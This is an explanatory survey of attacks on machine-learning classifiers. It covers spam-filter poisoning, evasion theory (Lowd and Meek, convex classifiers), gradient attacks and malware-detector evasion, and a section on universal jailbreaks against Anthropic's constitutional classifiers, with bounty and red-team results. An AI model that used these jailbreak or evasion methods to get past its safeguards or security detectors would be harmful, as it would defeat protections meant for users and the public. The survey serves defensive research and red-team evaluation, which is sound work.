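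An attacker who only wants to disrupt a victim's mail may not need to attack the classifier, because flooding the inbox, as in Barreno and colleagues' scheme, requires no influence over training. The clearest case of sabotage that Bursztein reports is similar. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan tried to hurt the CNN app in the app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings, which can damage an app without any classifier making a mistake. Bursztein also shows a black-market post on how to "use Google" to take out a competitor, so some people do try to turn abuse defences against their rivals. None of these sources compares the effort of attacking a classifier with that of disrupting the victim directly, but it is reasonable to guess that attacking the classifier is usually harder.

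### Retraining a shared filter

Spammers can open Gmail accounts and, like any other user, report messages as "not spam". Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly do this with huge amounts of spam to mislead the filter, and counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These attackers can use the "not spam" button to get attack emails labelled legitimate. In the Berkeley experiments, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim always trains on attack emails as spam, but they noted that an attacker who could get them labelled legitimate might mount stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox.

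A large spam operation, like the spammers on Facebook, benefits from broad failure because it depends on sending many messages and keeps changing their text. Disguising each new text takes effort, whereas a filter that has become more tolerant would also pass messages the group has not written yet. Because one filter serves all the recipients, weakening it once would help the spam reach all of them.

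It is less clear how broad a failure the groups wanted. Bursztein says that they try to move the boundary in their own favour, but not whether they reported only their own mail. If they did, the filter would mostly learn to accept that kind of message, and other spammers would benefit only as far as their mail resembled it. Bursztein also does not say whether any of the four attempts worked. Gmail combines a reputation system, two kinds of classifier and some undisclosed techniques, so misleading one of them may not be enough. Bursztein advises companies to limit how much of the training data a small group can supply, and to compare each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic before launching it. That comparison is more likely to reveal a large shift than a small one, which gives spammers another reason to settle for a small one.

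### Jailbreaks that work across many requests

Companies now place classifiers around their language models to stop dangerous uses. A positive here is a harmful exchange, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon and the model's answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets harmful content past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focus on universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that reliably work on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed answers.

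Their reason is that a weapon takes many steps to make. A person without training would need correct, specific help with most of them, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Nine answers out of ten may be worth almost nothing to this person if the tenth is missing, whereas the values of the malware files add up.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which a project has N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the project needs a detailed answer at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^N, or about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. A universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time raises the chance for ten steps to about 60%.

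The researchers call their model illustrative, and it probably overstates how well the defence works. Steps in one project resemble each other, so a method that works on one is more likely to work on the next. An attacker can also try again, combine several jailbreaks or look up a missing step elsewhere. A narrow jailbreak is enough for an expert who lacks only one piece of information.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a "constitution". To test a prototype, it ran a bounty programme in which an estimated 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total. Another language model graded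 the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant got six across all their reports. The 60% in the N-step model comes from that participant.

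The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Those attempts came from an automated test set, and no human attackers had targeted that version specifically. The 2025 paper therefore shows that the prototype strongly resisted human attackers, but not that the improved version, with its tolerable refusal rate, would do the same.

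Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of that gap by having people attack four successive designs that had low refusal rates. This time the attackers had eight questions to get answered. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal jailbreak gets such answers to all eight.

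| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a more expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

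The production version refused 0.05% of real traffic, and testers spent about 1,736 hours on it. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each, so the first generation was more fragile at a usable refusal rate than it had seemed in the 2025 bounty.

The counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The difference from the third design is well within chance. A zero in the last column guarantees little, because the third design has one and experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

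Modifying an attack to get past the classifier can make it less useful here too. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered hard science questions under two kinds of attack that had worked on the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The drop most affects attackers who need a long chain of correct answers, but the large difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that reduces accuracy less.

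A universal jailbreak, like the Cylance bypass, helps only the people who know it and use it, and the classifier still blocks harmful requests from everyone else. The danger is that one discovery, once shared, can help any number of people with any number of projects.

In June 2026, a public dispute arose over how much a narrow jailbreak should count. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers. The order reportedly followed warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known software flaws. Testers had found no universal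 jailbreak for Fable 5 in thousands of hours, although the company expected that somebody eventually would. It says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect the ones that succeed. When the models returned on 1 July, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

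The argument about long projects is weaker for hacking than for weapons. An intruder may need only one serious flaw in one program, and a narrow jailbreak could be enough to find it. Anthropic's stronger argument was that the flaws in question were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company has since proposed a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would separately score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover (Quartz, 2026).

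### When to model broad failure first

Defenders should prioritize broad evasion when each success is worth little alone and the attacker needs many. Examples include bulk spam and a weapons project by someone who cannot fill in what the classifier blocks. If a single miss does most of the damage, as with ransomware or a serious software flaw, defenders should start with targeted evasion, no matter how many customers share the classifier.

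An antivirus vendor whose customers all run the same model has to worry about a method that gets any file past it, because every attacker who learns the method can add to the losses. The worry is greater if the method is easy to share and a fix takes a long time to reach customers' machines. A single customer has more reason to ask whether a particular attacker could get a particular file through.

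A filter that retrains automatically on mail or reports from strangers is exposed to both the dictionary attack and mass mislabelling. Broad poisoning should be one of its owner's main concerns if a few accounts can supply a large part of the training data and nobody compares the new classifier with the old one before launch. If the owner limits how much data a few accounts can supply and makes that comparison, a focused attack is more likely to get through than a broad one.

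Defenders should give false positives the same priority when someone can profit from blocking legitimate input, or when frustrated users can switch the detector off. Before putting much work into this, they should check whether the same attacker could cause the same disruption by flooding the service. If so, the attacker could still use that easier method against a more robust classifier.

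## How a chosen sample is changed until the classifier passes it

An attacker who knows exactly how the classifier scores every input could find many versions of a sample that pass, but most of them would be useless. For example, a spam message with all the advertising removed would get past the filter but wouldn't sell anything. The attacker therefore wants the version that passes with the least modification.

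### The cheapest version that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, put this into a formula. Let x⁰ be the sample that the attacker would send if there were no detector, and let m(x) be the cost of sending x instead. The minimal adversarial cost is

MAC = min m(x), taken over all x with f(x) = 0.

The simplest cost function they use is linear:

m(x) = Σ mᵢ·|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|, summed over all features i,

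where xᵢ is the value of feature i and mᵢ is the price of changing it by one unit. For an email, xᵢ can be 1 if word i appears and 0 if it doesn't. The prices differ from word to word, since cutting the product's name from an advertisement does more harm than cutting most other words.

A hypothetical linear filter adds up word scores and flags any message that totals 4.0 or more. A spammer's message scores 5.1. Each harmless word the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.4 and carries a penalty of 1, because it makes the message a little clumsier. Removing a sales word lowers the score by 0.9 but carries a penalty of 3.

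| Change | Score | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 0 | Flagged |
| Add two harmless words | 4.3 | 2 | Flagged |
| Remove one sales word | 4.2 | 3 | Flagged |
| Add three harmless words | 3.9 | 3 | Passes |
| Remove one sales word, add one harmless word | 3.8 | 4 | Passes |

The minimal adversarial cost is 3. Adding harmless words is more efficient than removing a sales word because it lowers the score by 0.4 per unit of cost, compared with 0.3. Lowd and Meek show that if features can take any value and costs are linear, an attacker only needs to change the one feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. But words are either present or absent, so each harmless word helps only once. A spammer who knew just two of them would also have to remove the sales word, for a total cost of 4.

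A second message that scores 9.1 would need 13 harmless words, at a cost of 13. If each message is worth 10 to the spammer once it arrives, only the first is worth disguising. The filter's weights and threshold haven't changed, so it still blocks the second message and other people's spam, including messages that score 5.1 with no words added.

The least objectionable change that gets a sample past a filter depends on the sample and on how much the attacker objects to each kind of change, as well as on the filter, so a filter's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a sample must change. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* compared a naive Bayes filter with a maximum entropy filter, both trained on half a million Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both filters add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%,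 the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

The more accurate maximum entropy filter also had much larger negative weights than the naive Bayes filter. The researchers scaled the weights so that additions with a total weight of −1 would get the median blocked spam message through. On this scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. Disguising the median message would therefore take at least eight additions against naive Bayes, while a spammer who knew which additions to use might need only two against maximum entropy.

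Spammers who had to guess which words to add did worse. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, adding an estimated 112 words to each message would get half the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 would get half past maximum entropy. These filters date from 2004 and a 10% false positive rate is high, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the gap between guessing and knowing the weights is large.

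Nelson, Rubinstein and Huang (2010) proved in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that, for a broad family of classifiers, an attacker who can only submit messages and observe the results has an advantage over one who guesses.

### Following the gradient

A linear filter is easy to attack because a given word always shifts the score by the same amount. In a non-linear classifier the effect of one change depends on what else is in the sample, so the attacker can't rank all the changes in advance.

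In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient to decide how to change a sample. The gradient lists how fast the classifier's score changes with each feature, starting from the current sample. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights. For other classifiers, the attacker recalculates it after every step.

They also turned Lowd and Meek's problem around. Instead of looking for the cheapest sample that passes, their attacker looks for the lowest score within a fixed budget:

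minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here g(x) is the score minus the threshold, so a sample passes when g(x) is negative. The distance d measures how much the attacker has changed the sample, and d_max is the largest change the attacker will accept. The reason for the switch is that the smallest change that passes leaves the score just below the threshold, so a small adjustment by the defender catches the sample. In the spam example, the message that scores 3.9 fails if the filter's owner lowers the threshold to 3.8. If the spammer added five words instead of three, the message would score 3.1 and still pass.

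The search starts at the original sample and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step goes beyond the distance limit, the search moves the sample back to the limit. It repeats this until the score stops falling.

This can go wrong. A classifier learns little about regions where it has seen few training samples, and its scores there may be flat or close to meaningless. The search can wander into such a region and stop while the sample is still flagged. If the attacker is working from an estimate of the classifier, the sample may appear to pass and then fail against the real one. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

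minimise g(x) − λ·p(x), under the same distance limit,

where p(x) estimates how densely known benign samples are packed around x, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ at zero, the attacker only lowers the score. A larger λ pulls the sample towards real benign data, usually at the price of more changes, because the route is less direct.

They illustrated the difference with handwritten digits, making a classifier label a "3" as a "7". Without the extra term, the altered image was misclassified but hardly looked like a 7. With the term, it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

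The main experiment used PDF files, then a popular way of spreading malware. The researchers took 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 benign ones from the web, trained the detectors on half of the files and tested them on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Removing parts of a PDF can corrupt it, while adding parts is fairly easy, so the attack could only increase the counts, by at most 50 in total. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of benign files and then measured how many malicious files it missed.

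A linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary, missed almost all of the malicious files after only five to ten additions. Versions with a curved boundary were somewhat harder to evade. An attacker who didn't know the trained detector and built a substitute from 100 files was only slightly less successful.

Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because the gradient was close to zero around most malicious files, so the search hardly changed them. With the benign-data term added, the same networks missed far more malicious files. A defender who had tried only the plain method would have wrongly concluded that the network was safe. For the linear detector, the extra term made the attack less successful because it led the search along a less direct path.

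The data set was small, even for 2013. The experiment altered keyword counts, and the paper reports no test of whether a file with those counts would still open or cause harm.

### From feature vectors to working files

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier reads, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. A function φ turns an object z into its feature vector x = φ(z). The gradient method gives the attacker a vector that the classifier is more likely to pass, but the attacker must then find an object that has that vector.

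Turning a changed feature vector back into a real sample is easy for images, since the features are more or less the pixels and an attacker can set each pixel separately. For software, the feature mapping φ usually can't be inverted, because many programs have the same feature vector and many vectors belong to no working program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

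A change to a program also rarely affects just one feature. A new function call needs valid inputs and may depend on other code, and each of these can show up as a feature of its own. If the attacker wants to change the vector by δ, the altered program T(z) actually has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. These can push the score either way, and the attacker generally can't calculate them beforehand. In the spam example, suppose each harmless word needs a few more words around it to make sense, and these raise the score by 0.1. Each addition now lowers the score by only 0.3. Three additions leave the message at 4.2, which the filter flags, so the minimal adversarial cost rises from 3 to 4.

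Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real objects. The attacker must be able to make the changes, and the altered object must still do what the original did. It should also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes should survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

They also prove that if no permitted change to the feature vector evades the classifier, no altered object does either. The reverse doesn't hold unless the attacker can make every permitted feature change in a real object. A successful attack on feature vectors therefore leaves open whether a real object can evade the classifier.

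No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests to check whether altered malware still does what the original did. A claim that it still works means that it passed whichever tests they ran, and those tests vary widely.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* for dropping two of the four conditions, because malware only has to get past the detector, not a human analyst, and because they know of no machine learning malware detector that actually does this cleaning. Their argument seems right for a fully automatic scanner, but it is less convincing for a system like the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, which sends uncertain pages to people.

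### Do the altered programs still run?

Scano and colleagues tested more thoroughly than most whether altered Android apps still behaved like the originals. They ran the original and altered versions of each app on a real phone for four minutes while a program operated the app. An altered app passed if it didn't crash and made the same monitored calls to the operating system as the original.

They first applied the test to an attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had published with their theory. The attack adds pieces of benign apps to a malicious one and removes nothing, so the malicious behaviour was supposed to stay intact. The published code built only 4 altered packages from 100 apps against Drebin, a standard research detector, and none against SecSVM, a hardened version of Drebin. The 4 could be installed, but none would run. After one repair, the code built all 100 packages. All could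 be installed, but none of the 50 the team tried would run. After a second repair, all 50 ran, and either 32 or 38 of them also behaved like the originals (the paper gives both numbers).

The half-repaired attack would have looked completely successful under an installation test. But comparing calls may be too strict, because two runs of the same app can differ and a missing call isn't necessarily part of the malicious behaviour.

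The retest also indicates how large the side effects are. The older attack was expected to change an average of 5 features against Drebin but changed 20.7, and against SecSVM it was expected to change 13.3 but changed 26.6. With full knowledge of the detector, Scano and colleagues' own attack always succeeded and needed to change an average of only 1.0 feature against Drebin and 6.2 against SecSVM, so hardening can increase the number of changes an attack needs without stopping it.

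Of 50 apps altered by the new attack, 46 passed the behaviour test. Of the other four, two broke even when the researchers unpacked and repacked them without any changes, and the monitoring software failed on the other two. With a sample of 50, the true pass rate could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%.

The team then compared its attack with an earlier method, AdvDroidZero. Neither used knowledge of the detector, and each could submit up to 40 versions of an app. The table shows the share of 100 malicious apps that got past each detector, with the estimated share that got past and still worked in brackets.

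| Detector | Test apps from | DroidBreaker | AdvDroidZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2018 | 94% (86%) | 84% (48%) |
| SecSVM | 2018 | 96% (88%) | 89% (51%) |
| APIGraph | 2018 | 95% (87%) | 70% (40%) |
| MaMaDroid | 2018 | 100% (92%) | 93% (53%) |
| Drebin | 2020–2022 | 96% (88%) | 31% (18%) |
| SecSVM | 2020–2022 | 95% (87%) | 33% (19%) |
| APIGraph | 2020–2022 | 85% (78%) | 30% (17%) |

Each bracketed figure is the success rate multiplied by the attack's average pass rate in the behaviour test. This assumes that apps which evade a detector are as likely to work as any others, which may not be true. The same team also designed the winning attack and the test. Even so, the older method loses more than 40% of its apparent successes, which is too much to be explained by the details of the test.

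The detectors had caught every app in the table before it was altered. On the newer data, the three detectors missed between 23% and 25% of malware that nobody had disguised for the experiment, so an attacker who can use any malware that gets through may not need to change anything.

The results were weaker against commercial scanners. Scano and colleagues submitted their apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through about 70 antivirus engines. The average share of engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. A control that left the apps' code untouched lowered it to 22%, so some engines were relying on very superficial features. An attacker who has to get past one particular scanner can't tell from these averages whether a given file would pass.

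Other recent studies report high success rates but give less evidence that the altered files still work. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program by trial and error to choose which changes to make to an Android app and when to submit it to the detector. It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors, although it saw only their labels. Most earlier attacks start again with each sample, but this one learns a strategy that it can apply to new samples. That would reduce the work needed for each sample, which would suit a seller of evasion tools better than an attacker with a single file.

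McFadden and colleagues say their changes preserve behaviour by construction, because they only add code from benign apps. Pierazzi, a co-author, made the same argument for the attack that Scano and colleagues had to repair twice. If the new attack kept as many apps working as the repaired version did, its 78.8% would fall to between 50% and 60%. This is a rough guess, since the newer implementation may well be more reliable.

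Researchers have also checked whether altered Windows malware still behaves like the original. For *Tarallo* (2025), which describes an attack on detectors that watch what a program does when it runs, they ran the original and altered programs five times each in an isolated test environment. Behaviour stayed the same in 89% of cases.

In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with feature vectors that record which Windows functions a program lists as needed. Their detector sorts programs into malware and five kinds of benign software, such as office tools. They call their attack "targeted" because it aims for a particular wrong answer, one of the benign categories. Switching on 20 well-chosen features in each malware sample reduced the detection rate on those samples from 87.5% to 30%. The result varied a lot between the 20 repetitions, with a standard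 deviation of 18 percentage points.

Switching on 20 random features left the detection rate at 87%. Which features the attacker adds matters far more than how many, as with the random dictionary words in spam.

The researchers altered only ten real files. The average number of VirusTotal engines that flagged them fell from about 49 to 22. They say their way of changing the files keeps them working, but they don't report running the altered files to check.

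## Why evasion needs less knowledge than copying the classifier

Following the gradient requires the classifier itself or a good estimate of it, but many attackers have only labels. For example, a spammer with a test account on a webmail service can learn one label by sending a message and checking whether it reaches the inbox, which is called a membership query.

A spammer could send a filter enough queries to build a copy of it and then search the copy for weaknesses. Lowd and Meek pointed out in 2005 that this is more work than the goal requires. The spammer needs only one version of one message that gets through and still sells the product, so they don't need to learn the rest of the filter's decision boundary. The work saved depends on the shape of the classifier and on how the spammer weighs changes to the message, and in some cases there is no saving.

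### The ACRE problem

Lowd and Meek called their problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). The attacker starts with one sample that the classifier flags and one that it passes, knows which features the classifier uses, and can query it with any combination of feature values. The attacker's goal is to find a sample that passes and whose modification cost m(x) equals the minimal adversarial cost (MAC).

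A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a set of cost functions if one algorithm reaches this goal for every classifier and cost function in those sets, using a number of queries that grows at most polynomially with the number of features (D) and the length of the descriptions needed for the classifier and the two starting samples. If the algorithm only guarantees a passing sample with m(x) ≤ k·MAC, the set is ACRE k-learnable. With 100 features, a polynomial such as D² is 10,000 queries, while the exponential 2^D is about 10³⁰.

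The definition counts queries and ignores computing time. It also differs from the usual definitions of learning, which require a learner to be right about most inputs drawn from some distribution. This definition involves no distribution, and the attacker needs to find only one good sample.

The difficulty of evasion depends on the attacker's cost function as well as the classifier. An attacker who values all passing samples equally needs no queries, because one of the two starting samples already passes.

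### Linear classifiers

When the features can take any value, Lowd and Meek's algorithm for linear classifiers works as follows:

1. Start from the flagged sample and change its features one at a time to match the passing sample. The label flips within D queries, and the feature that flipped it must carry some weight.
2. Use a binary search on that feature to find a point very close to the boundary.
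3. Step a fixed distance away from the boundary, then measure how far each of the other features has to move to cross it. This gives every feature's weight relative to the first.
4. Return to the original sample and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the sample passes.

The resulting cost is at most (1 + ε)·MAC, for any ε > 0 the attacker picks. More precision takes few extra steps, since each step of a binary search halves the remaining error.

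However, this algorithm does copy the classifier, because after the third step the attacker knows all the weights approximately. A linear boundary is so simple that a few measurements per feature are enough to locate all of it. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues report that copying a linear classifier takes as many queries as evading it.

Copying a classifier can take more knowledge than evading it when features are Boolean (present or absent), like words in an email. The attacker can't change a feature gradually to approach the boundary, and it can be very hard to tell whether a feature matters. Suppose a classifier has four features, with weights of 14, 21, 35 and 0.5, and flags totals above 50. The last feature can change a label only if the others add up to exactly 50. They never do, because their weights are all multiples of 7 and 50 is not, so the last feature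 is irrelevant.

With hundreds of arbitrary weights, there is no such shortcut. The question becomes the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total. Lowd and Meek used this to prove that deciding whether a feature ever matters is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. Knowing all the weights wouldn't help, because the computation itself is hard.

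Lowd and Meek's second algorithm assumes that every change to the message hurts the spammer equally. It starts with a message that passes the filter and lists all the ways it differs from the one the spammer wants to send. It then shortens the list by undoing any change the message doesn't need in order to pass, and by replacing two changes with a single different one whenever the message still passes. It stops when neither step works.

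The final list is at most twice as long as the shortest possible one. If a list less than half as long existed, its most helpful change would do more than the two least helpful changes on the current list combined, so the algorithm would have found a replacement.

The algorithm can still stop too early. In the earlier example of a filter that flags scores of 4.0 or more, adding three harmless words that each lower the score by 0.4 brings a message from 5.1 down to 3.9. Adding two stronger words that each lower it by 0.6 would do the same. But replacing two of the weaker words with one stronger word gives 4.1, which the filter flags, so the algorithm stops at three words.

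The guarantee doesn't cover spammers who mind losing some words more than others.

### How many emails it took

Lowd and Meek tried the second algorithm on the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated spammer could add or remove only the words on a given list. One list had 23,000 English words, another had the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, and a third had 1,000 random English words. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of filter and list.

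| Filter | Word list | Words changed (median) | Queries (median) | Queries (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

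The median disguise required changing 11% to 17% more words than the minimum possible, and the worst required 50% more, well within the guaranteed factor of two. The spammer succeeded with the short lists while ignoring more than 99% of the filter's features. Against naive Bayes, the list of common words required changing 11 more words than the long list but took only about a tenth of the queries.

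These figures exclude trials in which swapping words in the body of the email never flipped the label, which left the search without a starting point. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes trials and 27.6% of the maximum entropy trials. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could fix this by also changing the subject line or by starting from different emails.

Each query is an email to a test account, so even the best median in the table means sending 9,000 emails to disguise one. On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek call the number of queries reasonable because a spammer can send them in parallel. That seems optimistic for a spammer who has to stay unnoticed. But they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say a spammer who knows something about email can manage with far fewer queries.

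### When one side of the boundary is convex

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a doughnut. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory in 2010 to classifiers for which either the flagged region or the passing region is convex. Both regions are convex for linear classifiers. The passing region is convex for some anomaly detectors, such as those that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it.

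Their attacker has the linear cost from earlier, also called a weighted L1 cost. The search keeps two numbers. C⁺ is a cost up to which the classifier is certain to flag everything, and C⁻ is the cost of the cheapest passing sample found so far. The MAC lies between them. The attacker tests the cost C = √(C⁺·C⁻), and the result replaces one of the two numbers. The number of rounds needed to come within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum is

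L = log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) ), rounded up.

If C⁺ is 1 and C⁻ is 16, the ratio between them shrinks from 16 to 4, then 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. Five rounds bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum evasion cost.

If the region that the classifier flags is convex, the attacker can test a cost C without checking every sample that costs at most C. With two features, these samples form a diamond around the original. With D features, the shape has 2 × D corners, and each corner raises or lowers a single feature as far as C allows. If the classifier flags all the corners, it must also flag everything between them, so C becomes the new C⁺. If any corner passes, C becomes the new C⁻, and the attacker has a better sample.

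With 100 features and five rounds, this takes at most 200 × 5 = 1,000 queries. A more elaborate version searches one direction for several steps before checking the others. It needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, but its guarantee is better than the simple version's only from about eight rounds upward. No method can do much better, because Nelson and colleagues proved that every algorithm needs at least D or L queries, whichever is larger, in the worst case.

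After those 1,000 queries, a vast number of classifiers would still be consistent with all the answers. An attacker who wanted to copy the classifier would have to find out which one is real, but an evader doesn't need to, because the sample they already have is close to optimal for every one of them.

*Learning convex bodies is hard* (Goyal and Rademacher, 2009) takes the same diamond shape in D dimensions and places a low pyramid on some of its 2^D flat faces. Every choice of pyramids gives a convex shape. A query can reveal whether one pyramid is there, but nothing about the others, so with 20 features an exact copy takes about a million queries. An evader whose sample sits at the centre can ignore the pyramids, because they leave the 40 corners where they were and no way out requires a smaller total change to the features than going through a corner.

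A rough copy could ignore the pyramids too, since with 20 features they add only about 5% to the volume in total. Goyal and Rademacher therefore combine many such shapes so that small errors build up. They prove that a copy with relative error ε takes at least 2^(c·√(D/ε)) queries, for some constant c, even if the copier also receives random points from inside the shape. This worst-case bound means that some convex classifiers are practically impossible to copy, but a typical spam filter may not be one of them.

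Evasion is much harder when the passing region is convex, as with the sphere around normal behaviour, because the diamond can touch that region along an edge while all its corners are still flagged. Nelson and colleagues instead use a random walk through the passing region, which takes on the order of D⁵ queries. This is polynomial, but with 100 features it means ten billion queries before constants and logarithms, so the result is of little practical use to an attacker.

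### Where the advantage disappears

The corner test works because a budget in L1 cost has few corners. If the attacker measures change by straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the samples within budget form a ball, which has none. To show that everything in the ball is flagged, the attacker has to surround it with flagged points, and in many dimensions that takes an enormous number. For a convex flagged region, Nelson and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least

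( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With 100 features, an attacker who accepts twice the minimal distance needs about 1.3 million queries, and one who wants to be within 10% needs about 10³⁷.

The table compares how the number of queries grows, leaving out constants and, for D⁵, logarithms.

| Classifier | How the attacker counts cost | Near-cheapest evasion | Copying |
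|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sum of changes | L + √L·D | About the same |
| Flagged region convex | Sum of changes | L + √L·D | Exponential in √D at worst |
| Passing region convex | Sum of changes | D⁵ | Exponential in √D at worst |
| Flagged region convex | Straight-line distance | Exponential in D at worst | Exponential in √D at worst |

The last row means that straight-line attackers can't be sure of having found a sample at nearly the smallest possible distance from the original, not that they fail. The corner search still gets them within a factor of roughly √D of that distance, or about ten times it with 100 features. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the sample can change before it becomes useless.

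Some classifiers make low-cost evasion hard under almost any cost function. In Lowd and Meek's example, a classifier with D Boolean features passes exactly two samples. The attacker has one of them, but the other would have a much lower cost. Each failed query rules out only one combination of features, so without luck the search can take up to 2^D queries. The attacker can still evade the classifier with the sample they have, but the cost may exceed the value of the attack.

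Real detectors rarely have a convex set of flagged samples or a convex set of passing ones. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues note that passing samples may form separate pockets, and that a search can miss a pocket even when it lies arbitrarily close to the attacker's original sample. If the detector flags the corners of a region, points between them may therefore still pass. The attacker may still find a sample that passes, but won't know whether another one is much closer to the original.

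All of these theorems also assume that the attacker can query any list of feature values. A real attacker faces the inverse feature-mapping problem and may not know what the features are. The theorems also assume that the classifier stays the same during the search. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether the search would work against a detector that retrains on the queries. They also observe that starting the queries from the sample the attacker wants to hide makes the attacker's intentions easier to guess.

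There is less theory comparing evasion with one sample to evasion with most samples. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who queries the classifier and then, without further access, has to succeed on at least half as many inputs as someone who knew the classifier completely. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, with training data on two parallel lines, one for each class. The attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples, because knowing the boundary in one place reveals almost nothing about the boundary elsewhere.

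Głuch and Urbanke leave an attack on one given point as a separate, unanswered question. In this example it presumably takes far fewer queries, since only the nearby training examples affect the labels around that point. With a linear classifier on the same data, the gap disappears, because two binary searches find two points on the boundary, which determine the whole line. A targeted attacker would then learn how to get everyone's samples through without extra queries.

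### Neural networks

Nobody has a comparable guarantee for evading large neural networks, but experiments show roughly how many queries it takes. In the label-only setting, researchers start from an input that the network classifies correctly and look for a small change that alters the label. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first such attack on image classifiers needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later attacks needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer.

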